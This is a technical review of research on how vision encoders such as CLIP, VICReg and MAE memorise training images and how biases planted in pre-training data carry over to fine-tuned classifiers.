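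The target model encodes the caption of a training image and retrieves the public images that match it best. An object detector lists the objects in these images, and the researchers calculate recall, the share of objects in the original image that also appear in the retrieved ones. They repeat this with a reference model, a second CLIP model trained on different pairs. If the original shows ten objects and the target model's images contain six of them, its recall is 60%. If the reference model's images contain four, its recall is 40%. Precision is the share of objects in the retrieved images that also appear in the original.

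For the model as a whole, the recall gap is the share of training images on which the target model has higher recall than the reference model, minus the share on which the reference model has higher recall. The precision gap is defined in the same way. Without memorisation, both gaps would be about zero.

After 200 epochs on 10 million pairs from LAION, the gap between the target and reference models was 9.1% in precision and 9.2% in recall. Both gaps shrank as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs. Memorisation was also very uneven. For the ten training captions closest to a public image, the target model's precision and recall could exceed the reference model's by more than 30 points.

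Hiding a random part of each caption during training reduced memorisation the most. With 30% of the words and word fragments hidden, the precision gap fell to 3.4% and the recall gap to 3.8%, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%. Hiding half of them reduced the recall gap to 1.9%. Stopping training after 20 epochs also reduced memorisation but did not eliminate it, and it lowered accuracy more.

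*Captured by Captions* (2025), which introduces a different measure called CLIPMem, points out that counting objects misses spatial relationships and visual patterns, which a model could also remember. For example, this test would not detect that a model had memorised where the ketchup bottle stood.

### Testing released encoders

The original test cannot be used on most released encoders because it needs a second model trained in the same way on other images from the same dataset. If an encoder was trained on all of ImageNet, no other ImageNet photographs are left for the second model, and for web-scale data a second model would be very expensive to train. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second model with a simpler one that only has to learn which objects go with which backgrounds.

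Let v be a photograph's background, t its true object, and μ(t|v) the probability of that object given the background, across all the images from which the training set was drawn. They define a photograph as memorised if someone can infer t from the model's representation of v, even though t is not the object with the highest μ(t|v). Suppose a certain kind of crop showing water comes with a duck 40% of the time, a pelican 30% and a black swan 10%. Correctly inferring a duck then counts as correlation, and correctly inferring a black swan counts as memorisation.

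Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues estimated the best guess with two models. One was a ResNet-50 trained to name the object from a background crop. The other was a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from tags such as "stove" and "kitchen" that another model assigns to the crop. Both learned from 300,000 ImageNet photographs, and the test used 300,000 others, so neither model could have memorised the test photographs.

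To check the method, the researchers trained VICReg and Barlow Twins models on part of ImageNet. The test with the ResNet-50 gave these models about the same déjà vu scores as the original test, which used a second self-supervised model. DINO scored much lower, as it had in the earlier study.

Among the released versions of the three encoders, VICReg and Barlow Twins again memorised more than DINO, but all three memorised less than the versions trained on 300,000 images. For one photograph that the released VICReg encoder had memorised, the background crop led to the correct label "shopping cart" with that encoder, while both simpler models gave other labels. The simpler models did correctly predict "microwave" from kitchens and "gondola" from water with poles.

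Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the released encoders memorise less because they were trained on more images and therefore generalise better. Meehan and colleagues had found that dataset size made almost no difference, but they tested only up to 500,000 images, while the full training set has about 1.3 million. The difference may also have other causes. The released encoders may have been trained with different settings, and their training data included the public images used to infer the labels, unlike the training data in the original test.

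For CLIP, a language model replaces the second CLIP model used in the original test. It finds the public captions most similar to the training image's caption and predicts the objects in the images paired with those captions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared the two tests on a CLIP model trained on 40 million stock photographs. The results were similar only with some settings. With 10 retrieved images and 10 predicted objects, the precision gap was 7% using the language model and 6% using a second CLIP model. With 100 retrieved images and no limit on the number of objects, the gap was 19% or 22% using the language model, depending on how they retrieved the images for CLIP, and 5% using the second CLIP model.

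The result for a released CLIP model trained on 15 million pairs from the YFCC collection also depends on the retrieval method. The precision and recall gaps for ten objects were both about 7% when CLIP matched the caption with public captions, and both about 14% when it matched the caption directly with public images, as in the original test.

Some of this gap may not be memorisation. A second CLIP model differs from the first only in its training pairs, but a language model has never trained on pictures. CLIP may therefore be better than the language model at predicting what a picture with a given caption contains, even if it did not train on that picture. Running the same comparison on images outside the training set would measure this advantage.

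### How reliable the comparison is

The reference model gives only a rough estimate of what correlation can explain. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared the reference models for VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO, all trained on the same images, and found that the sets of photographs the models labelled correctly overlapped by only about 40%. Changing the reference model would therefore move many photographs between the memorised and correlated groups. The score for a whole model is more stable, because much of this noise averages out.

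A weak reference model also makes memorisation look more common, because anything it fails to predict from the background can count as memorised. When the naive Bayes classifier used five tags per crop instead of one, its predictions improved and the déjà vu scores fell. A better classifier might lower them further.

The crops can also make the test understate memorisation. For images without bounding boxes, Meehan and colleagues used the lower left corner as the background. The scores followed the same trends but were slightly lower, probably because some corners contained part of the object, which let the reference model recognise it.

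Near-duplicate images are a harder problem. Jayaraman and colleagues explain that a copy of a training image in the public set makes the test overestimate memorisation, because the model can retrieve the copy. A copy in the reference model's training set makes the test underestimate it, because both models have learned from the same picture. Such copies are common. When the researchers kept only one image for each caption, their collection of stock photographs shrank from 239 million image-caption pairs to 103 million.

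Similar photographs within the target model's own training set also make the definition less precise. Suppose set A contains five photographs of the same dam taken from the same spot, and set B contains none. The target model can link the water to the dam and the reference model cannot, so the test counts all five as memorised. But a model trained on only four of them would probably make the same link, so strictly speaking the target model has memorised the dam rather than a particular photograph.

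Different measures of memorisation can disagree, as they do for masked autoencoders (MAE). *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) found that MAE had a much higher déjà vu score than other self-supervised methods but a lower score on the paper's own measure, SSLMem. The paper suggests that hiding most of the image creates a strong correlation between pieces of background and the object, which the déjà vu test detects.

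This explanation is incomplete. A reference model trained in the same way should also learn any correlation that holds across many images, so the comparison would remove it. If the link holds for only one photograph, it is memorisation by the test's definition. MAE may really memorise more such links, since it is trained to predict hidden parts of an image from visible ones.

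## Memorisation scores and the effect of memorisation on later tasks

The déjà vu test covers one kind of memory, the link between a background and an object. A more general score measures how much a model's answer on an image depends on having trained on that image. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it for a classifier:

mem(i) = P(correct on image i, trained on all images) − P(correct on image i, trained on all images except i).

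The probabilities are over repeated training runs, which differ in, for example, their random starting weights. Suppose one training image is a photograph of a bobsled taken from directly above. If 95% of the networks trained with it label it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. For an ordinary side view, the figures might be 99% and 97%, giving a score of 0.02.

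The average score over a training set is expected to equal the gap between training and test accuracy. The score can miss memorisation that the déjà vu test detects. If a network would recognise the dam in a photograph without having trained on that photograph, the score is zero, even if the network has also memorised the water.

Leaving out one image at a time from a set of 50,000 would take millions of training runs to estimate every score to within about 0.1. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images. Of their 2,000 ImageNet networks, about 1,400 trained on any given image and about 600 did not, so the same networks can be used to score every image. If 1,330 of the 1,400 and 120 of the 600 classify the bobsled correctly, the score is again 0.75. Because each network trains on 30% fewer images than the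 full training set contains, the scores are probably a little too high.

### Rare cases and the long tail

Feldman wanted to explain why networks that fit even mislabelled images can do well on new ones. A class is usually a mixture of smaller groups. The class "bird" includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few groups are common, but there is a long tail of rare ones, many of which contribute only one image to the training set. Feldman assumes that a model can't do well on such a group until it has trained on an example from it, and the only way to fit that example is to memorise its label.

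Whether memorising a group's only training example is worthwhile depends on how rare the group is. If the training set has n images and the group makes up about one in n of all images, new images from the group will appear, and memorising the example helps to classify them. If the example is an outlier, memorising it hardly improves accuracy. A learner can't tell from one example which case applies, so it has to memorise both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy.

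Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 groups, 50,000 training images and group frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the training images are then the only ones from their groups. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these images has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. When an image is the only one of its kind in the training data, the learner has no better guess than the label it came with. In a common group, the learner can get the right answer from the other images, and memorising the error can do harm. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman on the benefits of memorisation and suggests that memorising rare data can also help a model combine rare features.

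Feldman and Zhang looked for evidence in networks trained on ImageNet, where about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. That fits the theory, but removing an image does more than prevent a network from memorising it. Images with high scores are, by definition, hard to predict from the rest, so a network probably learns more from them than from random images, even apart from memorisation.

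A high score also doesn't distinguish useful images from useless ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, points out that rare images that help with a test image can score as high as mislabelled ones that help with nothing. Feldman and Zhang also measured influence, which is the same difference in accuracy calculated for a test image instead of the training image itself. On ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were each paired with just one training image.

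Removing the influential images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and retraining lowered accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs from 72.1% to 45.4%. This accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy. It is the best evidence for the long-tail argument, because the loss falls on the images that resemble the missing ones. But some of the effect comes from flaws in the datasets. The fewer than a fifth of pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

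In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen encoder had trained on every image and already placed the unusual ones near others of their class. Most of the memorisation was therefore in the encoder, which people reuse for later tasks.

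### Encoders trained without labels

Feldman's score needs a label, which self-supervised training doesn't have. SSLMem, the measure from *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, uses the agreement between altered copies of an image instead. Let x′ and x″ be two random alterations of image x, such as two crops, and let d be the distance between their representations. With f for encoders trained on x and g for reference encoders trained without it,

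SSLMem(x) = average of d(g(x′), g(x″)) − average of d(f(x′), f(x″)).

If the copies are 0.9 apart for the reference encoder and 0.4 apart for the other, the score is 0.5. An image whose copies are close together for both encoders scores near zero. The published scores are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

The researchers trained one pair of encoders per experiment. On CIFAR-10, both encoders trained on the same 40,000 images, and each also trained on 5,000 of its own. For a masked autoencoder (MAE), the memorisation score averaged 0.31 for images that only one encoder, f, had trained on and about 0 for the shared images. It averaged 0.10 for test images that neither encoder had trained on, although these should also score near zero, so small differences in the score mean little. Atypical images scored highest, as they do with Feldman's score.

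To test whether memorisation helps on later tasks, the researchers removed between 500 and 16,000 of the most memorised images from a pre-training set of 25,000 and trained a new encoder on the rest. Removing these images reduced linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10 more than removing random images did. A larger experiment used an MAE that was pre-trained on ImageNet images and then fully fine-tuned to outline the objects in a picture. The outline score below measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

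| Removed before pre-training | Outline score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.4 | 69.9% |
| 10,000 random images | 45.1 | 68.9% |
| 10,000 most memorised | 44.8 | 68.3% |
| 20,000 random images | 44.4 | 67.6% |
| 20,000 most memorised | 43.8 | 66.5% |

The direction is consistent, but the differences between removing random images and removing memorised ones are small. The ImageNet accuracies vary by nearly a point between runs, about as much as those differences. The earlier objection applies here too, since removing an unusual image takes away everything the model would have learned from it.

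Two other experiments reduced memorisation without removing any images. One added a penalty for giving copies of an image similar representations. As the penalty grew, both memorisation and accuracy on later tasks fell. But these encoders are useful because they give copies similar representations, so the penalty would probably lower accuracy even if memorisation had no value. The other experiment used differential privacy, which limits how much one image can change the weights and adds noise to the updates. The strictest setting lowered the average memorisation score from 0.31 to 0.11 and accuracy from 69% to 34%. However, this noise also interferes with learning general patterns.

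Some memorisation may also be unnecessary for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred passes through the data, while the memorisation score continued to rise.

Memorisation can affect both the speed and the result of later training, but faster training does not imply better accuracy on new images. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which pre-training on random labels made later fine-tuning faster, and attributes such effects partly to the size of the learned weights and partly to their structure.

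### Images with the wrong caption

CLIP models can memorise a perfectly ordinary photograph if its caption is strange. CLIPMem, from *Captured by Captions*, therefore scores the image and the caption together. It starts with an alignment score for model f:

A(f) is the similarity between the image and its caption, minus the average similarity between the image and unrelated captions, minus the average similarity between the caption and unrelated images.

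CLIPMem is A(f) − A(g), where f is the tested model and g is a reference model trained without the pair. If A(f) is 0.6 and A(g) is 0.3, CLIPMem is 0.3 before rescaling.

The researchers trained CLIP models on COCO and shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs that only model f trained on. The shuffled pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the rest. This makes sense because a reference model has no general knowledge that would connect a picture with the wrong caption. Among the pairs with their real captions, those with the highest scores had vague or useless text, including "I am unable to see an image above". Pairs with precise captions, such as one describing a yellow and blue fire hydrant, scored lowest. Models memorised pairs even after a single pass through 7 million web pairs. The most memorised captions again described little of the picture,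 and one was mostly an email signature.

They then removed the most memorised pairs and trained again. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose sharply as the first 100 or so pairs were removed and then declined. Somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs, it fell below the accuracy obtained by removing random pairs. On a sample of a web dataset, this crossover came later, between 1,600 and 3,200 pairs. The proposed explanation is that wrong captions have the highest scores and rare but valid pairs come next, so removal first deletes errors and then useful examples.

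To check this, the researchers used an ordinary classifier, where they could control the number of label errors. They flipped the labels of 200 CIFAR-10 images, trained the classifier and removed images in order of Feldman's score. Accuracy peaked after about 200 removals, as the explanation predicts, and stayed above the result for random removal until about 3,200. The next 3,000 images were not necessarily harmful, because the gain from the first 200 removals could keep accuracy above the random-removal result even while it was falling.

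Varying the captions during training or adding noise to their representations also reduced memorisation. The first score in the table is the average over the 20% of pairs with the highest CLIPMem.

| Captions used in training | CLIPMem, top 20% | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One per image | 0.552 | 63.1% |
| Five, chosen at random each time | 0.531 | 62.4% |
| Five, each used equally often | 0.540 | 64.9% |

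Random choice reduced memorisation the most but did not improve accuracy, so lower memorisation is not enough by itself. Moderate noise gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%, with an average CLIPMem of 0.417 instead of 0.438. Strong noise raised memorisation and lowered accuracy to 52%.

*MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure to models that also learn from sound or video. It adds up the similarities between the parts of a sample, subtracts their similarities to unrelated samples, and compares the result with that of a reference model. In a model trained on videos and captions, samples with mismatched captions again scored highest. When the model also learned from sound, the highest scores belonged to samples whose sound, picture and text were barely related.

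Adding noise also improved these models, but it is a common way to improve training whether or not a model memorises anything. Wang and colleagues therefore added the same amount of noise to different groups of samples in a model of sound, images and text. In the table, retrieval means using the sound and the image to find the right text among the top five results.

| Samples that received noise | Retrieval | Zero-shot accuracy | MultiMem |
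|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 25.4% | 0.332 |
| Random | 37.2% | 25.5% | 0.329 |
| Least memorised | 36.1% | 25.0% | 0.338 |
| Highest loss | 39.9% | 30.9% | 0.280 |
| Largest gradients | 40.4% | 31.1% | 0.281 |
| Most memorised | 43.3% | 35.1% | 0.262 |

The choice of samples matters, and selecting them by memorisation score works better than selecting them by loss. The images were spectrograms, which plot a recording's frequencies over time, so the gain may differ in size for photographs.

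### Predicting random labels

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested for memorisation without a reference model. They gave each training image a random label, fixed throughout training, and added a linear layer trained to predict that label from the encoder's representation. They trained the encoder itself only on the real class labels. Because the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the added layer can predict it only if the representation identifies individual images.

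For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels, out of 100,000 possible ones. It failed on an untrained encoder. However, a good encoder might also give distinctive representations to images it never trained on, so without a reference model, the 70% does not strictly measure memorisation.

On CIFAR-100, this accuracy hardly correlated with Feldman's score across images (0.08), although repeated estimates of the accuracy agreed closely (about 0.9). Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman's score mostly measures how unusual an image is. For example, two near-identical photographs can both score low even if the network has memorised both, because it can predict the label of each from the other.

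The extra layer can also be used to suppress memorisation, by training the encoder to make its predictions fail. The results depended on the data:

- On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. Reshuffling the random labels after every pass, which makes them impossible to learn, gave no improvement.
- On ImageNet with deliberately wrong labels, the improvement was substantial.
- On small subsets of ImageNet, suppression did not help, although memorisation was stronger there.
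- On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell for two different architectures. Part of the loss came from near-duplicates between the training and test sets.
- On a version of ImageNet with very unequal classes, the network no longer learned the classes with fewer than 80 training images.

Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset has too few examples of each kind of image, and hurts or makes no difference when it has enough. The result for classes of unequal size supports this most directly, because the losses are in the classes with the fewest images.

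The gain on ImageNet is harder to interpret. Suppressing memorisation in the last layer increased it in several earlier layers, so memorisation may have shifted to those layers instead of disappearing. When the researchers suppressed it after every layer, test accuracy did not improve.

### What the model retains

Removing memorised images hurt the self-supervised encoders but at first helped CLIP, probably because the examples CLIP memorises most have bad captions. An MAE trains without labels or captions, so it has no wrong ones to memorise, and its highest memorisation scores are for unusual pictures.

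Researchers have tested the harm from wrong labels directly in classifiers by planting errors. The evidence for CLIP is incomplete because the shuffled captions show only that errors get the highest memorisation scores. The claim that deleting errors caused the gain relies on the experiment with flipped CIFAR-10 labels.

The influential pairs on CIFAR-100 and the results on small ImageNet classes also give direct evidence that rare but valid images help classifiers. For pre-trained encoders and later tasks, the evidence comes mainly from removal experiments, which can't separate the benefit of memorising an image from the benefit of training on it.

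Some rare examples, such as a photograph of a waterbird on land, are valid and correctly labelled exceptions to a spurious rule. Deleting this photograph would remove evidence against the rule that water means waterbird. Bayat and colleagues showed for linear models that the harm comes when the model fits such an example through a detail specific to that image, such as the twigs behind the bird, instead of the bird itself. The evidence from deep networks, such as that of You and colleagues, is indirect.

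Memorising the same photograph can therefore help or harm performance on later tasks, depending on whether the network retains the bird's feathers or the twigs. The scores in this section measure how much training on an image changes the output, but not which part of the image causes the change, so none of them can be used to distinguish these two cases.

In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) tried to separate memorisation from reliance on widespread spurious patterns in images of prostate tissue. They trained one set of networks on stained tissue and another on infrared images of the same tissue, then removed the 5% of training images that were hardest to learn. Test accuracy stayed about the same for stained tissue and rose by 2.4 points for infrared. They conclude that the stained-tissue networks had mostly memorised the hard cases, which did little damage, while the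 infrared networks had used spurious patterns to fit them. But the infrared accuracy was uncertain by about 5 points either way, and removing mislabelled tissue among the hardest images could produce the same gain.

None of these experiments planted rare images, wrong captions and exceptions in a single pre-training set and then measured accuracy on later tasks. The distinction between the three is therefore only a possible explanation that fits the separate results, and its parts have been tested mostly in classifiers and linear models.

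## Which biases survive adaptation to a new task

A biased encoder does not always lead to a biased classifier, because the new training data can correct the bias. If the new data contains the same bias, the classifier might have learned it even from an unbiased encoder. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses the term "bias transfer" only where the pre-trained model's biases cause those of the adapted model. To test for this, researchers adapt two pre-trained models that differ in the bias to the same new data and compare the results.

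### Why a bias can survive

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the basic mechanism with a linear classifier that scores an image x as w·x. Its weights w come from training on a large source dataset, and training now continues on a smaller new one. For a new image x_i with label y_i (0 or 1), one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss adds

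−η(σ(w·x_i) − y_i) x_i

to the weights, where η is the step size and σ turns a score into a probability. Everything in front of x_i is a single number, so each step adds a multiple of a training image. After any number of steps, the weights are

w_new = w_source + Σ a_i x_i

for some numbers a_i. Now take a pattern v that is absent from the new images, in the sense that v·x_i = 0 for all of them. Then w_new·v = w_source·v, so the classifier responds to the pattern exactly as it did before. Such patterns always exist if there are fewer new images than input dimensions.

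For example, suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the second is 1 if the picture contains a yellow square and 0 if it doesn't. Source training has produced the weights 0.4 and 2, so a square adds 2 to the score for "dog". The new images contain no squares, and training now minimises the squared difference between the score and +1 for dogs or −1 for cats. This moves the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 2, because the second number is zero in every new image. The classifier is now perfect on the new data, but a cat with a square scores −1 + 2 = 1, which means "dog".

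If half of the new dogs and half of the new cats had squares, the only weights that fit every image would be 1 and 0, and training would reach them. Training can therefore unlearn a cue that appears equally often in both classes of the new data, but not one that is absent from it.

A linear probe can also keep a bias, even though it starts with a new head. Suppose the frozen encoder turns each image into the single number r = 0.4x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and x₂ is 1 if the image contains a square and 0 otherwise. The head can only rescale r. If the new data has no squares, the head learns to multiply r by 2.5 so that dogs score 1 and cats score −1, which gives the square a weight of 5. If squares are equally common on cats and dogs, r is −0.4 for a plain cat, 0.4 for a plain dog, 1.6 for a cat with a square and 2.4 for a dog with one, so no cut-off separates the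 cats from the dogs.

| Final weights on animal and square | No squares in the new data | Squares on half of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Both original weights trained | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Only a new head trained | 1 and 5 | Always in the ratio 1 to 5 |

Real encoders output hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a head can often cancel part of a cue's effect if the new data contains the cue. In full fine-tuning of a deep network, unlike in the example, the weights respond to many patterns, so training on pictures without squares can still change how the network responds to a square. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, also weakens reliance on a cue that the new data does not support.

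### A yellow square on ImageNet dogs

To test whether a bias survives adaptation, Salman and colleagues planted a cue by adding a yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on the modified dataset, then adapted it to several other datasets without the squares.

They added the square to test images that the adapted model had classified correctly and measured the share it then got wrong. Because a square can cause errors just by covering part of the picture, they compared the result with that of a network pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet.

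With a linear probe, the network pre-trained on the altered ImageNet was more sensitive to the square on all the new datasets in the comparison. With full fine-tuning, the effect was smaller but still present. Other standard architectures were tested only on CIFAR-10. The bias consistently transferred to their linear probes, but after full fine-tuning they were all more resistant to it than the ResNet-18. The main results may therefore overstate how much of the bias generally survives full fine-tuning.

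Putting the square on more dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but did not consistently make the adapted network more sensitive. The bias transferred even when only a small share of pictures were marked. It is therefore hard to use the strength of a bias in the original network to predict how much of it will transfer to a new task.

The researchers then added squares at random to the new training data, so the squares no longer indicated any class. As in the two-number example, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but a linear probe did not fully remove it.

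Fine-tuning only the last few layers may not fully remove a network's reliance on a shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer was responsible for this reliance. Earlier layers typically contributed more to encoding the spurious cue, while later layers contributed more to losing the core features.

### People, gender and tennis balls

A yellow square is an unusually simple cue, so Salman and colleagues also tested cues that occur in ordinary photographs. In the first test, they trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats in COCO photographs selected so that people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then adapted it to 485 new photographs of each animal without people. The adapted network was still highly sensitive to people, whether they used a linear probe or full fine-tuning.

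The comparison network was trained only on pictures without people, but its predictions also shifted slightly when people were present. The researchers suspect that other objects in those photographs caused the shift. This is a reason to compare the two networks instead of looking at the biased one alone.

The second test used faces from CelebA and the task of telling old from young. In the biased source data, 80% of the young faces were women and 80% of the old faces were men. The researchers adapted the network to three new sets of 10,000 faces, each with as many old faces as young ones:

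- only women
- 80% women and 20% men
- equal numbers of women and men

Gender did not predict age in any of these sets, but networks pre-trained on the biased source were more sensitive to gender in every case than networks pre-trained on a balanced source. This held both with linear probes and after full fine-tuning.

The linear argument does not cover the result for the mixed sets, where the cue was present and balanced but full fine-tuning still did not remove the network's reliance on it. Age and gender affect many of the same parts of a face, such as the skin and the hairline, so they may be harder for a network to separate than a dog and a square. The faces also came from the same dataset and the task did not change, so the network could keep most of its old solution.

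Finally, the researchers looked at biases that they had not planted but that arise from standard ImageNet training. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, and adding a yellow circle or a fence pattern to a picture makes a standard network more likely to predict the corresponding class. CIFAR-10 has neither class. The researchers added these patterns to all the CIFAR-10 test images and compared networks adapted from ImageNet with networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

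The adapted networks gave some answers far more often than others, both with linear probes and after full fine-tuning, while the networks trained from scratch spread their answers almost evenly over the ten classes. The same happened with the fence on pictures of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and with the tennis ball on pictures of aircraft, birds and scenes and on CIFAR-100. A cowboy-hat pattern had a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

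This is good evidence that ImageNet training causes the skewed answers, but weaker evidence that the tennis-ball class does. A network trained from scratch also lacks everything else ImageNet teaches, so a better comparison would be a network trained on ImageNet without that class. Evenly spread answers show that the errors did not favour a particular class, but the network could still have made many of them.

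### Correcting the bias through the new data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained all the layers of a ResNet-50 and asked how much new data it takes to remove an inherited bias.

They trained one network to classify CelebA faces as men or women, as a strongly biased starting point. They trained three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces, as less biased ones. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes and measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men. For example, if a model detects eyebags in 10% of the women without them and 30% of the men without them, the difference is −0.20.

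The gender network led to more bias than any of the other three networks for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags). A regression on all 11, each at two levels of correlation with gender, suggested that inherited bias mattered more when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the new data, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute.

With enough new data, the gender network and a less biased network ended up with the same bias. This took about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags. These figures are rough, and earrings still counted among the four inherited biases at 1,024 images, although their bias was the smallest of the four. When data was scarce, a network trained from scratch was less biased than either, but also much less accurate.

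Collecting thousands of images is not always possible, so Wang and Russakovsky also tried changing the make-up of a small dataset. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags in both the new training data and the test data. The researchers raised this share in the training data only, by collecting different images or reweighting existing ones. The table shows the results for MoCo, a self-supervised encoder, with 1,024 images. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random face with eyebags higher than a random face without them, so guessing gives 0.5.

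| Women among training faces with eyebags | AUC, new images | Bias, new images | AUC, reweighted | Bias, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Using new images to move from 20% to 30% cut the bias by about two fifths without lowering the AUC. Reweighting worked less well but needed no new images. With only 128 images, reducing the bias took larger changes. On 5,000 COCO images, an encoder pre-trained on pictures of places kept its AUC of 0.84 for recognising chairs while the bias shrank from −0.024 to −0.002. However, the trends were less regular on COCO than on CelebA.

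The experiment shows that the composition of the new data has a large effect on the final bias, but it doesn't show how much inherited bias the new data removed. The 20% training set was itself skewed towards men, so some of the −0.46 must come from fine-tuning. Practitioners may not need to separate inherited bias from bias learned in fine-tuning, since the remedy is the same for both.

Wang and Russakovsky found something similar for objects that pre-training had covered poorly. They fine-tuned encoders on 128 images to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. When 10% of these images came from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, an ImageNet encoder got 8.4% right, compared with 13.1% for an encoder pre-trained on a more geographically diverse collection. With 20% from Dollar Street, or about 13 more relevant photographs, the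 ImageNet encoder reached 21.7%. This shows the value of adding relevant images, but the more diverse encoder would probably have improved with them too, so the choice of encoder may still matter.

Another option is to correct the encoder before anyone reuses it. *BiasFlow* (2026) froze a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender, and then fitted a new head to recognise smiling, using data with its own gender imbalance. Worst-group accuracy on smiling was 79.6% when the original training included a penalty on the gender-related direction, and 74.0% without it. Other results were mixed, partly because a new task can need information that was spurious for the old one.

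### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That explains the yellow square result well, since balanced data removed the bias with full fine-tuning but not with a linear probe. It doesn't explain the results for people, faces and tennis balls, which also held after full fine-tuning.

The studies also differ in whether the new data contained the cue. Wang and Russakovsky's face data always included both women and men, so training could correct a reliance on gender. Salman and colleagues often removed the cue completely, as they did with the people beside the dogs. Training on more photographs of dogs and cats without people would do little to change the network's response to people.

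The two studies conflict most directly over CelebA, where both used full fine-tuning on women and men. Salman and colleagues still found a gender bias with 10,000 balanced faces, more than twice the number at which the bias converged for eyebags. The results probably differ because of the choice of attribute. Wang and Russakovsky deliberately left out attributes that look different in women and men, such as "young", which is the attribute Salman and colleagues tested. Wang and Russakovsky's regression also suggests that a bias survives longer when the attribute is hard to learn and gender is easy to learn.

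The source tasks differed as well. Salman and colleagues' network had already learned to rely on gender when predicting age, and its new task was again to predict age. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to predict gender and then had to learn a different task. The architectures also differed, and the ResNet-18 retained the yellow square most.

The two studies are compatible if the advice is specific enough. Balanced examples of a cue, together with full fine-tuning, can remove a model's reliance on it, but this takes more examples when the cue is hard to separate from the property of interest. If nobody knows about the cue, the new data may not contain it, and its absence does not protect against the reliance. For example, someone who adapts an ImageNet model to CIFAR-10 has no reason to consider tennis balls as a possible cue.

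### When correlated tasks flatter an encoder

Accuracy on the new task may not reveal an inherited cue, and the cue can even increase it. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (Mohamud and Brink, 2025) describes two imaginary users. Alice trains a network to tell dogs from cats, and Bob reuses it to tell outdoor scenes from indoor ones. If dogs appear mostly outdoors and cats mostly indoors, Alice may have unknowingly solved much of Bob's problem.

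One experiment used pairs of digit pictures, placed side by side, to control the correlation between two tasks. Alice trained a network to name the left digit, and Bob reused it to name the right one. With probability β the right digit was the same as the left, and otherwise it was random, so the correlation between the two labels was exactly β. When Bob retrained only the last layer, his accuracy rose steadily with β. Retraining more layers helped him less when β was high.

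Alice's results show how a network trained to name one digit comes to depend on the digit beside it. Her fully connected network had to name the left digit, which came from a photographed house number, while the right digit was handwritten and easier to read. Its accuracy rose from 78% at β = 0 to 98% at β = 1, where the right digit always gave the answer. An attribution method confirmed that the network relied more on the right half of the picture when the two digits matched.

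An encoder can keep some information that its training never rewarded. Even at β = 0, where Alice had no use for the right digit, Bob's accuracy was roughly 50% to 70% on handwritten digits and 20% on house numbers, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Starting Alice's training with zero weights on the right half of the picture made little difference, because training still shifted those weights slightly.

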